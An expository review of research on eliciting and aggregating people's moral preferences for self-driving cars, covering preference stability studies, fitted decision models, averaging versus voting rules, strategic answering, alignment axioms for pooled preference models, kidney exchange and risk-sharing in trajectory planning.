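Active learning depends more on the program's assumptions than random questioning does, because the program uses its assumed model and the earlier answers to choose each new question. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated respondents who broke these assumptions in various ways and asked each one up to 50 questions.

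The best active method kept its advantage when the simulated people had fixed weights but answered with random errors. It lost nearly all of that advantage when the weights varied from one question to the next. It also gained little when people decided by if-then rules that a weighted sum could not represent, or used several features that the program did not know about. The results were worst when people changed their minds partway through. With five features the program usually recovered, but with ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, it often did worse than random questioning because it had based its later questions on answers that no longer applied.

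Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers should find out how stable people's preferences are before relying on active learning. Giving recent answers more influence, or discarding the first few, would help when people change their minds, but only if researchers expect such changes.

Respondents can also give more information per question if they are allowed to say that they can't decide. In simulations of active learning, Flanigan and Si found that this option considerably reduced the number of questions needed, even with a single button for both indifference and inner conflict. A forced answer shows only which option a person prefers, while "I can't decide" can show that she values the two almost equally. Real people may not use the button much, though. Participants in Johnston and colleagues' study could say they were indifferent, but did so for only 9% of questions, and more than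 half never did.

Some priorities cannot be learned from such questions, however many a person answers. In an example from Flanigan and Si, a rule must give a benefit to one of two people in each of two cases. The respondent mainly wants each person to benefit once, but she slightly prefers one of them, a relative. When she considers one case without knowing what happens in the other, her wish for equality favours neither person, so her slight preference decides every answer. A rule fitted to her answers gives both benefits to the relative, which is close to the worst outcome by her own standards.

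Flanigan and Si prove that no method can recover the weight of a priority like this from comparisons of single cases. They propose first asking people to state their priorities, in writing or through structured questions, and then using those statements to interpret their choices.

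## Do the fitted models capture how a person actually decides?

Fitted weights can miss a person's priorities about the rule as a whole. People may also change their minds between surveys, or use rules of thumb that no weighted sum can represent. Researchers have tested this most closely on kidney allocation. They describe two patients, ask which should get the only kidney, and fit weights to these forced choices, much as Noothigattu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues did with crashes. A fault in that procedure is likely to affect the crash studies too, though perhaps not to the same degree.

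### The same question up to twenty times

One set of weights can describe a person only if she would answer much the same way next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in two studies, reported in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They invited people to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each session. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. In the larger study, these six pairs appeared twice per session, and 52 people answered at least half of all the questions.

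Three of the six pairs were easy, with over 99% of choices going to the same patient. The other three divided people, and participants departed from their own usual choice on these pairs 12% to 14% of the time. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and had an elderly dependent, while the second would gain 20 years and had none. Only five of the 52 participants made the same choice every time on all six pairs. Someone who picks the same patient 86% of the time has a 14% chance of giving the answer she usually rejects if she is asked once, and about a 24% chance of giving two different answers if she is asked twice (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

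Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. On that pair, participants averaged 13.7 seconds on their unusual answers and 9.1 on their usual ones. When asked to confirm a choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain the reversals either, because one of the easy pairs differed on all five features. The best predictor was the gap between the patients' scores, calculated from each participant's estimated weights. Across the three hard pairs, Boerstler and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between that gap and the consistency of the answers.

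A random-utility model predicts these reversals. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a score gap of 1.8 means that a person with fixed weights picks the higher-scoring option 86% of the time. The reversals are still a practical problem, because a person's answers to close calls are the most informative about her weights but also the least reliable.

To look for changes in the weights themselves, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and used each model to predict the answer for every possible pair of patients. They also had a computer answer the participants' questions by a fixed rule, to see how much two models would disagree just because 60 answers are too few to determine the weights precisely. The table shows how often two models made the same prediction.

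| Models compared | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| One person, two sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Two people, all their sessions | 75% | 73% |
| The fixed rule, two sessions | 88% | 89% |

Participants fell seven to nine points short of the fixed rule, which the researchers take as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the computer made no errors, so random errors by people with fixed weights could explain some or all of the shortfall. People seem to agree with themselves only about six points more than with strangers in the second row, which looks even worse. That comparison is a little unfair because the models in that row learned from up to ten times as many answers, which makes them more precise.

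It is uncertain whether crash dilemmas produce as many reversals as kidney dilemmas. Boerstler and colleagues warn that results might be very different for self-driving cars. But they also cite work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong on sacrificial dilemmas like the trolley problem, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their answer, so reversals are probably not limited to kidney dilemmas.

### A change of mind or a slip?

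*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by several of the same researchers, analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Participants again reversed themselves 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often on harder pairs. The new finding was that models fitted to sessions further apart in time agreed less. The correlation is weak (−0.12), but random slips at a constant rate would not produce one, so something about how people answered must have shifted.

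The researchers divided participants at the median in two ways, by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and by how well their session models agreed. This gave four groups:

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Agree | 147 | Relied on fewer features |
| Consistent | Disagree | 49 | Relied on fewer features |
| Inconsistent | Agree | 55 | Kept using many features |
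| Inconsistent | Disagree | 153 | Kept using many, but reweighted them |

A median split puts about half of any sample on the unstable side, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. But models trained on one person's answers made errors 16 percentage points more often in the last group than in the first. In three of the four sessions tested, a model trained on one session also tended to get worse for the last group as more questions went by. Cars that followed their owners' moral profiles would need to update some of those profiles regularly.

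It is less clear what to update them to. A participant might weigh six features on Monday and only two on Friday. If she has worked out what matters to her, the car should follow Friday's answers, but if she was tired of the survey by Friday, Monday's are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons. Their sample may understate the problem because it leaves out 823 people who passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions. People who drop out of a survey may be less careful than those who stay.

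Another approach uses a person's consistency as information. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) took two sets of answers from the Duke University group behind these studies and trained one model on all participants together. They then added a measure of how consistently people had chosen the same patient. Across three learning algorithms and the two data sets, adding it changed accuracy by a negligible amount, between −0.7 and +0.2 percentage points. Separate models for each person, without that measure, were 89% to 92% accurate and did best in five of the six comparisons.

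### What people say they are doing

A model that correctly predicts nine in ten of a person's choices may still reach its answers differently from that person. In the interview study *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, 20 Americans each judged three pairs of patients and were asked to explain their choices aloud. Two of the three pairs came from the hard pairs that Boerstler and colleagues had used.

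Half of the participants applied thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before using it. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents. One of them said that a child's suffering at losing a parent is enormous whether there is one child or two. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

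A weighted sum misrepresents such a person however many questions she answers. Suppose she adds 2 to a patient's score for having at least one dependent, and nothing for additional ones. The weighted sum has to give every dependent the same weight. If she sees the three comparisons below equally often, the best-fitting weight is about 0.9.

| Dependents of the two patients | Her probability of choosing the one with more | The fitted model's |
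|---|---|---|
| One against none | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Two against one | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Two against none | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The fitted model gives too little weight to the first dependent and some weight to the second, which the person doesn't care about. The equivalent in a self-driving car dilemma would be someone who cares whether a group includes a child but not how many children it includes.

Participants also took shortcuts when the features favored different patients. Some decided by the one feature they cared about most, while others gave each patient a point for every advantage. Several ignored a feature if the patients hardly differed on it. A feature's relevance could also depend on other features. Two participants said that dependents matter only if they are young, or if the patient is young enough that the dependents probably are too. Another gave more weight to waiting time when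 the patients were close on everything else.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about a feature as they talked. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but then counted it as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. A participant who chose a patient with a dependent over a patient who would live ten years longer added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

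In the interviews, 20 people explained three choices each, and people can give reasons that played no part in what they chose. The interviews also don't rule out the weighted sum. When the researchers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that weighing the features and adding them up was closest to how they decided, though they could only rank their weights, not put numbers on them.

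### Editing the features before comparing them

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built these habits into a model with two stages. In the first, the person edits each feature, for instance by ignoring it, applying a threshold, or counting each extra unit for less. In the second, she combines the edited features and compares the two patients. If the second stage is the Bradley-Terry formula, a patient's score is

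u = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + h_d(x_d)

where x₁ to x_d are the patient's features and h₁ to h_d are editing rules that a program learns from that person's answers. If every rule just multiplies its feature by a number, this is the ordinary weighted sum. For the woman in the table, the rule for dependents would give 0 for none and 2 for one or more, and the model would match her probabilities exactly.

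An editing rule can also depend on the same patient's other features. For example, it can count dependents only if the patient is young. Giving waiting time more weight when two patients are otherwise close is harder to represent because it depends on both patients, so the second stage would have to do it.

Cousins and colleagues derive this type of model from a few requirements on how people choose. One is that the order in which the patients appear should make no difference. Another is that the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C should determine the probability of choosing A over C. They fitted the model to kidney decisions and report accuracy similar to or better than that of earlier models.

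The main advantage is that a person can read the editing rules and say whether she recognises them. Accuracy alone can't show that she decides this way, because different procedures can lead to the same choices. The flexibility also means that more numbers have to be estimated from the limited number of answers each person gives. A feature with five levels may need four numbers where a weighted sum needs one.

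### Ten acceptable crashes

Even a perfect model of how someone judges single cases can miss a priority that person has about the whole rule, as in Flanigan and Si's example of the relative. Flanigan and Si represent a person as having several priorities, each of which ranks complete rules for the machine.

Suppose a city has ten crashes in a year, all on crossings whose two halves have separate signals. In each crash, the car must hit either a person on foot or a wheelchair user. The lights change too quickly for wheelchair users, so each time the person on foot is crossing on green and the wheelchair user is still on the road after the light has turned red. A respondent mainly wants the two groups to share the deaths equally, and slightly prefers to spare whoever has the green light. Asked about any one of these crashes, she reasonably spares the person on foot. A car that follows her answers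 kills ten wheelchair users and nobody else, which she would never accept.

To see why her main concern disappears, take one crash and fix what the car does in the other nine. Then ask how much better a priority does if the car spares the person on foot instead of the wheelchair user. For the preference about signals, the answer is the same whatever happens in the other nine crashes. For equal shares it is not. Flanigan and Si score this kind of priority by taking each group's actual share of the harm minus its fair share, squaring the differences, and subtracting them from zero. If wheelchair users die in k of the other nine crashes and each group's fair share is one half, the advantage of sparing the person on foot is

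(9 − 2k) / 50

This is 0.18 if no wheelchair user has died and −0.18 if nine have. The respondent doesn't know k, but every possible outcome of the other nine crashes has a mirror image with the groups exchanged. The advantages and disadvantages therefore cancel exactly, leaving only her slight preference about signals. Flanigan and Si's proof about such priorities relies on this kind of symmetry.

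When the symmetry is imperfect, the priority affects the respondent's answers, but the model may misrepresent it. Suppose the signals are the same for everyone, and the respondent thinks people on foot should bear 55% of the deaths because there are more of them. In the average case, hitting the person on foot brings the shares slightly closer to her target, so she leans that way in every crash. A model with a small weight against people on foot fits her answers perfectly, so the researcher could not detect the error from the fit, but a car that follows the model hits the person on foot all ten times.

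The argument assumes that respondents treat every possible pattern of other crashes even-handedly. But a respondent might suspect that wheelchair users already fare worst in crashes and answer so as to protect them. Her answers would reflect that concern, but the model would represent it as a preference for sparing wheelchair users in every crash, even after they had become the safer group. Flanigan and Si cite research showing that people care about fair distribution, but they did not test how respondents handle this concern when judging one case at a time. A survey could test this directly by describing two complete records, one with ten dead wheelchair users and one with five deaths in each group, and asking which is better.

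### When people cannot decide

Flanigan and Si tell indifference from inner conflict by adding up the weighted evidence for each option separately. A choice between two strangers of the same age might produce evidence of 0.03 on one side and 0 on the other, while a choice between a child and two adults might produce 0.45 and 0.40. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences, 0.03 and 0.05. Flanigan and Si also look at the totals, 0.03 and 0.85. A low total means indifference, and a high total with a relatively small difference means conflict.

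McElfresh and colleagues' 2021 paper *Indecision Modeling* had already proposed several models of indecision. In some, indecision depends on how far apart the two options' scores are, and in others on how desirable the options are. According to Flanigan and Si, participants in McElfresh and colleagues' kidney experiments often chose to say they were undecided when given that option. Participants in Johnston and colleagues' intensive-care study rarely did, so the rate evidently varies with the task or the wording.

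Flanigan and Si also read the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of them. That probably overstates how often people are undecided. The interviewers built the first pair around a conflict between two features the participant cared about, and picked the other two pairs because earlier participants kept changing their answers to them.

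How much harm a forced answer does depends on how undecided people choose it. In simulations with five features, Flanigan and Si had undecided respondents flip a coin, go by their most important priority, or favour the person most like themselves. The learner treated every answer as an ordinary noisy choice. The error in its estimates of the weights was 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The loss from its decisions, as a share of what was at stake by the respondent's own standards, was as follows.

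| How undecided respondents answered | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed their top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favoured people like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The averages are reassuring for everyday allocation, but less so for a car, which may face very few such dilemmas and cannot make up for a bad decision in one with good decisions in others.

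At a moderate level of indecision, letting the simulated respondents say "I can't decide" brought the average loss after 25 questions down to 0.03%, compared with 1.2% for forced answers, even when the forced answers followed the learner's assumptions exactly. Discarding the questions that respondents could not answer was worse than forcing an answer, with a loss of 1.8%. Forced answers did better only when respondents were undecided about nearly everything.

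The simulated respondents reported their indecision honestly, but real ones might press the button to avoid a hard question, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. The gains could also shrink if a survey asked random questions instead of letting a program choose them.

### Does the noise cancel out?

If the goal is one rule for all cars, random errors matter little with millions of answers, because one person's slip largely cancels another's. If 80% of people would spare the larger group and each answer has a 10% chance of being reversed, a survey will record 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 74%. The errors pull the result towards 50% but don't change which choice has the majority. A researcher who asks some questions twice can estimate the error rate and correct for it.

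Averaging does not help when many people's answers are off in the same direction. In Keswani and colleagues' study, the two groups that came to rely on fewer features made up almost half the sample. If they did so because they were tired, averaging their later answers will not recover the features they neglected. The effects of wording and viewpoint don't average out either if everyone sees the same version of the question.

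More data also cannot fix a model that has the wrong form. If everybody treated dependents as the woman in the table does, a million answers would give a precise estimate of 0.9 for the weight, but the model would still predict 0.71 when the true probability is 0.50. If everyone in the city shared the respondent's concern for wheelchair users, they would all answer according to the signal, and the survey would show near-unanimous support for a rule they all reject.

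## How can many people's preferences be combined into one rule?

Even with a perfect model of each person's preferences, a car would still need a way to decide when people disagree. There are several sensible ways to combine their preferences, and they can give opposite answers. The best-known proposal for cars is the voting system that Noothigattu and colleagues built from the Moral Machine data.

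### One average voter

The system merges separate models of 1.3 million voters into one. Each voter's model has 23 weights. Twenty are for the kinds of character, and the other three are for the number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

To merge the models, the system averages each weight over all voters:

w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

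Here w₁ to w_N are the voters' lists of weights. The car scores every available outcome with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score. Because a score is a weighted sum, the car would pick the same outcome if it scored each one with every voter's own weights and then averaged the scores.

Noothigattu and colleagues would have preferred a merged model that reproduces the full spread of the voters' rankings, but they saw no straightforward way to calculate one, so they matched the average scores. They merged the models in advance because a car in an emergency has only a split second to decide, which they considered too short to consult millions of voters' models.

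To find out how much is lost by merging the voters' models, they ran 3,000 test dilemmas. For each one, they drew voters at random and used each voter's own model to rank the outcomes. They then combined these rankings with the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an outcome one point for every outcome ranked below it. The averaged model picked the winner of this simulated vote 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten.

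These figures measure only the loss from averaging. Both winners come from the fitted models, so they can match and still differ from what the voters wanted. This could easily happen with about 14 answers per voter. In simulations with 20 voters and ten features, models fitted to 30 answers per voter led to the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers per voter raised this to 92.4%. Hierarchical estimation, which also uses other people's answers, reduces the problem.

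### Why the voting rules agree

Voting rules often disagree. Suppose that 100 voters rank three paths a car could take.

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Left | Middle | Right |
| 35 | Right | Middle | Left |
| 25 | Middle | Right | Left |

Plurality counts only first choices, so the left path wins with 40 votes. Under the Borda count, the middle path wins with 125 points and the left path comes last with 80. The car's designers therefore have to choose a voting rule and justify their choice.

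Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of rule doesn't affect the outcome once the averaged model replaces the voters. Their proof relies on a relation they call swap-dominance. One path swap-dominates another if every ranking that places the first above the second has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with the two paths swapped. In the table, neither the left nor the middle path swap-dominates the other, because left-middle-right has more supporters than middle-left-right, but right-middle-left has more than right-left-middle.

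In the averaged model, every simulated voter is a copy of the same average voter, and the copies differ only by random noise, which has the same shape for every path. A ranking that places a higher-scoring path above a lower-scoring one is thus at least as likely as the same ranking with those two paths swapped, so the highest-scoring path swap-dominates all the others. That path therefore wins, alone or tied, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in someone's ranking. Plurality, the Borda count and most other familiar rules meet these conditions.

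In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) extended the result to weaker forms of dominance, such as a majority preferring one option to another. They consider the agreement among rules useful to designers, who can defend a decision by citing the merits of all of them. But the differences between real voters are not just noise, and the rules agree only because the averaging has already settled the voters' disagreements.

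### Averaging is not voting

Suppose that 60% of voters have a weight of +1 on sparing the younger of two groups, and 40% have a weight of −2. The groups are otherwise the same. The average weight is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2

so the averaged model spares the older group. A vote goes the other way. With the normally distributed noise that Noothigattu and colleagues assume, a voter with a weight of +1 spares the younger group 84.1% of the time, and a voter with a weight of −2 does so 2.3% of the time. The share of votes for the younger group is

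0.6 × 0.841 + 0.4 × 0.023 ≈ 0.51

If every voter simply backed the group with the higher score, without noise, the younger group would win by 60 to 40.

A vote counts everyone equally, however strong their preferences, while an average gives more influence to voters with larger weights. A weight measures how consistently someone chooses, not how much they care, so larger weights don't show that the 40% care twice as much and should have more influence. Changing a weight from −2 to −4 doubles the voter's effect on the average, but it only lowers the probability of sparing the younger group from 2.3% to 0.003%, a difference too small to detect with a survey of 14 questions.

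Short surveys also make the size of the weights somewhat arbitrary. With 14 answers and 23 weights, some set of weights will often reproduce every answer a voter gave, and doubling those weights then fits the answers even better. Their final size depends on when the fitting program stops, or on any penalty for large weights. Scaling every voter's set of weights to the same overall size would remove this effect. It would also reverse the result in the example, because 60% at +1 and 40% at −1 average to +0.2.

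The 98.2% agreement suggests that such reversals are rare in Moral Machine dilemmas. They are most likely to occur when voters are closely divided, which is also when the choice of method is hardest to defend to the losing side.

### Minorities and strategic answers

Averaging can also give a minority less influence than its share of the population. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a population of two groups, where the members of each group agree with each other. Each group reports a list of weights of the same overall size, and differences between outcomes are equally likely to point in any direction. The table gives the percentage of disputed cases that the minority wins under these assumptions when everyone answers honestly.

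| Minority's share of the population | If the groups agree on half of all cases | If they agree on one case in six |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% | 13% |
| 40% | 37% | 26% |

Under averaging, the minority always wins less than its share, and it does worst when the two groups disagree most. A majority vote on each case would give the minority nothing, because every member of the larger group would vote the same way each time. The objection that averaging is unfair to minorities therefore applies more strongly to case-by-case voting.

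The minority does worse if people answer strategically. Suppose 70% of people care only about the number of lives, and the other 30% care only about whether people cross legally. Honest answers give average weights of 0.7 on lives and 0.3 on the law. But members of the majority could report a weight of 0.90 on lives and −0.43 on the law, as if they wanted cars to spare jaywalkers. The two groups' weights on the law then cancel out (0.7 × −0.43 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0), and the car considers only the number of lives.

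The minority cannot pull the average back towards its own view, whatever answers it gives. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed case whenever the two groups reach a stable state, in which neither could gain by changing its answers. No such state exists if the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed. They also argue, less formally, that members of a group need not coordinate and only need to know how large the groups are and where the average lies.

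Visitors to the Moral Machine probably answered honestly. The researchers set up the site to study how people judge moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and visitors had no reason to think their answers would control any car. A regulator who announced that a survey would set the rule for every car in the country could not count on the same honesty.

Feffer and colleagues discuss two alternatives that remove the incentive to lie in their two-group setting. The first takes the median of each weight instead of the mean, but the majority then wins every disputed case even when everyone is honest. The second draws one person at random for each decision and follows that person's preferences, so a 30% minority would win 30% of disputed cases. However, who survives a crash would then depend on who was drawn, and economists have long considered the method unattractive because it leaves too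 much to chance. Feffer and colleagues do not think a better formula will be enough, and they suggest that the groups also discuss their differences.

### Pooling everyone's answers

Many models pool everyone's decisions instead of representing each voter separately. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, fitted one set of weights to millions of Moral Machine decisions. Companies that train chatbots on people's ratings also usually fit one scoring model to all the raters' comparisons.

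Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, if the model can give every option any score and people compare all pairs of options equally often. An option's Borda count here is the average probability that it beats another option. In the example with weights of +1 and −2, people chose the younger group 51% of the time, so a pooled model would give it a slightly higher score. Averaging the voters' separate models favours the older group, so two standard ways of analysing the same answers lead to opposite rules.

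Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. A model trained on their pooled ratings leaves the grant out, which slightly benefits most users but seriously harms the few who need the money. They also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone if it does not know who answered. But they warn that giving extreme preferences their full weight could let a small group impose its views on everyone else.

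The Borda count favours widely acceptable options over options that some people love and others hate, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). Some people will see this as an advantage in a rule about crashes, because everyone has to live with the rule.

A more serious weakness for cars is its sensitivity to near-copies of an option. Suppose that 60% of people prefer staying in the lane to swerving, and the other 40% prefer swerving. Then add a second way of swerving that everyone considers slightly worse than the first. The 60% rank the options lane, first swerve, second swerve, and the 40% rank them first swerve, second swerve, lane. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, staying in the lane earns an average of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points, and the first swerve earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. The first swerve now wins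 because an option that nobody would choose was added. Driving software compares many nearly identical paths, so this could happen often if it chose among them using voters' rankings. The averaged model avoids the problem because adding a lower-scoring path cannot change which path scores highest. For pooled models, Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that reweighting the comparisons can remove most of the effect of near-copies.

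Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a model estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign of disagreement, even if nobody recorded who gave which answer. They tested the method on chatbot data in which some raters had judged how helpful a reply was and others how harmless it was. A standard model trained on the mixture gave the higher score to a harmful reply in 25.1% of test cases designed to provoke one. The rate was 13.4% for a model that estimated ranges and scored each reply near the bottom of its range, and this model was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness. A self-driving car could fall back on a simple default, such as braking in its lane, when the range is wide.

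### When everyone agrees and the model does not

A combined rule should at least prefer one outcome to another when every voter does, a requirement economists call Pareto optimality. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that models fitting one set of weights to everyone's pooled choices can violate it. The result covers the Bradley-Terry model and almost every similar fitting method. These models can also violate majority consistency, which requires a model to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever it can produce one.

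*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a construction with only four options. In the version below, two thirds of voters care only about having more of feature X, and one third care only about having more of feature Y.

| Option | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 1.52 | −2.04 |
| 4 | 1.88 | −2.75 |

Every voter prefers option 2 to option 1, because option 2 has slightly more of both features. The voters disagree about all the other pairs. The weights that best fit the pooled answers are close to −1 for X and −1 for Y. They reproduce the two-to-one majorities for options 3 and 4 well, but they rank option 2 below option 1. This error barely worsens the model's fit, because the two options are nearly identical.

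The averaged model of Noothigattu and colleagues does not have this fault, because an outcome that scores higher with every voter's weights also scores higher with the average of those weights. But unanimity hardly ever occurs among 1.3 million people, so majority consistency is the more relevant test for cars. Averaging fails that test in the example with weights of +1 and −2, where it goes against the 60% who favour the younger group.

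Ge and colleagues designed a method that passes both tests. It first computes each option's Copeland score, the number of other options it beats by majority. It then fills the ranking from the top. An option is eligible for a position if some set of weights could put it there without contradicting the positions already filled or any unanimous preference, and the method picks the eligible option with the highest Copeland score. The method needs only the majority's choice on each pair and a list of the unanimous pairs, but a survey would have to estimate these from a small number of answers per person.

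Two papers from 2026 study simpler fixes. Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible models are not enough, because polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks can still violate unanimity. Changing the questions helps more, as they prove that, under certain conditions, a pooled model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference evenly and the options always differ by the same amount. Even then, the model can violate majority consistency. The Moral Machine's comparisons were far from even, because most of its dilemmas isolated one of six features.

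*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) instead adjusts the scores of individual options by as little as possible until the ranking passes both tests. These adjustments don't help with options that nobody has compared, which would include almost every real crash. The paper's second method therefore looks for weights that cause few violations without adjustments. On data from real deliberations, these weights produced 16.12% fewer violations than a standard pooled model.

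### More than one summary, or a lottery

Summarising the voters with a few models instead of one, as Noothigattu and colleagues suggest, would preserve some of the disagreement. In the earlier example, a model with a weight of +1 for 60% of voters and another with −2 for the remaining 40% would reproduce the vote exactly. The eight moral types in Nowak's model of aid decisions could serve the same purpose, if real people do fall into types. With several models, however, the swap-dominance theorem no longer applies, so the designer must again choose between voting rules.

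Separate rules for each country would reflect the differences between the Moral Machine's three clusters of countries. Feffer and colleagues cite the argument that people's views depend on local context, which is lost when researchers merge answers from around the world. But people within a country also disagree, usually about the same things, so anyone writing a national rule would still have to decide how to treat the minority who disagree with it.

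Several newer methods for training language models work directly from the share of people who prefer each option to each other option, without using scores. Halpern and colleagues describe one called Nash learning, which chooses at random among the options, with probabilities set so that no single option would beat its choice on average. It is most useful when majority preferences form a cycle. If three equal groups rank three paths ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. No path beats both of the others, so the method gives each a one-third chance. If one path beats all the others by majority, the method always chooses that path, so it offers a permanent minority no more than an ordinary vote does.

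None of these methods can recover preferences that the questions missed. For example, Flanigan and Si argue that people's answers about single cases can leave out a concern about how deaths are shared over a year. When they do, every way of combining those answers will ignore that concern.

### Kidneys and surplus food

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. A computer looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. For example, one pair may have a type A patient and a type B donor, while two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not both, so one patient will go without a kidney. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) used public preferences to break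 such ties.

They first asked 100 people which features of a patient should count and which should not. Eighty said age should count, more than for any other feature, although the question had given age as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. Another 289 people then compared all 28 pairs of eight imaginary patients. The table shows how often they chose each of four of these patients.

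| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | None | 94.0% |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 76.8% |
| 70 | One drink a month | None | 56.1% |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 43.5% |

Because everybody compared every pair, these percentages are also Borda scores. Freedman and colleagues fitted one weight to each kind of patient, and the exchange breaks ties by adding up the weights of the patients who would receive a kidney. Noothigattu and colleagues caution that such weights do not measure how much treating a patient is worth, but in the simulations the exact weights made little difference as long as the order of the patients stayed the same. Using the weights did considerably raise or lower the chances of receiving a kidney for patients in pairs with hard-to-match blood types.

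Using preferences only to break ties also limits the harm they can do. The exchange will never give up a transplant because the public disapproves of a patient's drinking. Freedman and colleagues still present the work only as a demonstration, and say that doctors, policymakers and patients would need to help set real weights.

A project with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, involved the people affected. Its system recommends which of several hundred organisations, such as food pantries, should receive a donation of surplus food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many of them answered up to 100 comparisons, and according to Noothigattu and colleagues, the resulting models predicted about 90% of their choices. The project used the Borda count to combine the voters' preferences.

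With so few voters, averaging their weights into one model was unnecessary. A car could also avoid averaging by using a random sample of voters. Scoring ten paths with the 23 weights of 1,000 voters takes 230,000 multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in about a thousandth of a second. The sample's vote would differ from a vote of the whole population only when the vote was close, so lack of time is not a good reason to prefer averaging to voting.

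## How could a vehicle's software act on these preferences?

The rules described so far choose between outcomes, such as the deaths of two adults or the death of one child. Driving software seldom has to make such a choice. Several times a second, it compares paths the car could take over the next few seconds, each of which puts several people at a small risk. This process, which engineers call trajectory planning, runs throughout every trip, so any moral weight used in it would also affect ordinary driving.

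### The statistical trolley problem

In Inside Science's *The Moral Dilemmas of Self-Driving Cars* (2018), Moral Machine researcher Azim Shariff describes cars that always drive slightly closer to a bicycle lane on one side than to a truck on the other. This makes them a little less likely to hit other vehicles and a little more likely to hit cyclists. Over millions or billions of such situations, a car's position determines whether more cyclists or more passengers die, even though it will hardly ever look like an ethical problem. Shariff and his colleagues call this the statistical trolley problem.

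Suppose that each time a car passes a cyclist, driving 10 centimetres closer to the bicycle lane raises the chance of killing the cyclist by one in 100 million and lowers the chance of killing a passenger by the same amount. Nobody in the car would notice the difference, but over 10 billion passes, about 100 more cyclists and 100 fewer passengers would die.

The distance a car keeps from the vehicle ahead also affects who bears the risk of a crash. A short gap behind a motorcycle puts most of the risk on the motorcyclist, while a short gap behind a truck puts it on the car's own passengers. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) compares the ethics of self-driving cars to the ethics of bull bars, metal frames on the front of a car that protect the car but can make a collision worse for a pedestrian. Engineers cannot avoid the issue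 by keeping every car in the middle of its lane, because that also divides the risk in a particular way.

### Two paths

In a simple case, a car can take one of two paths past a cyclist. The table shows the expected harm to each person: the probability of a collision times its severity, rated from 0 to 1. Real risks are usually far smaller, but dividing all these numbers by a million would not change the comparison.

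| | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Path B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

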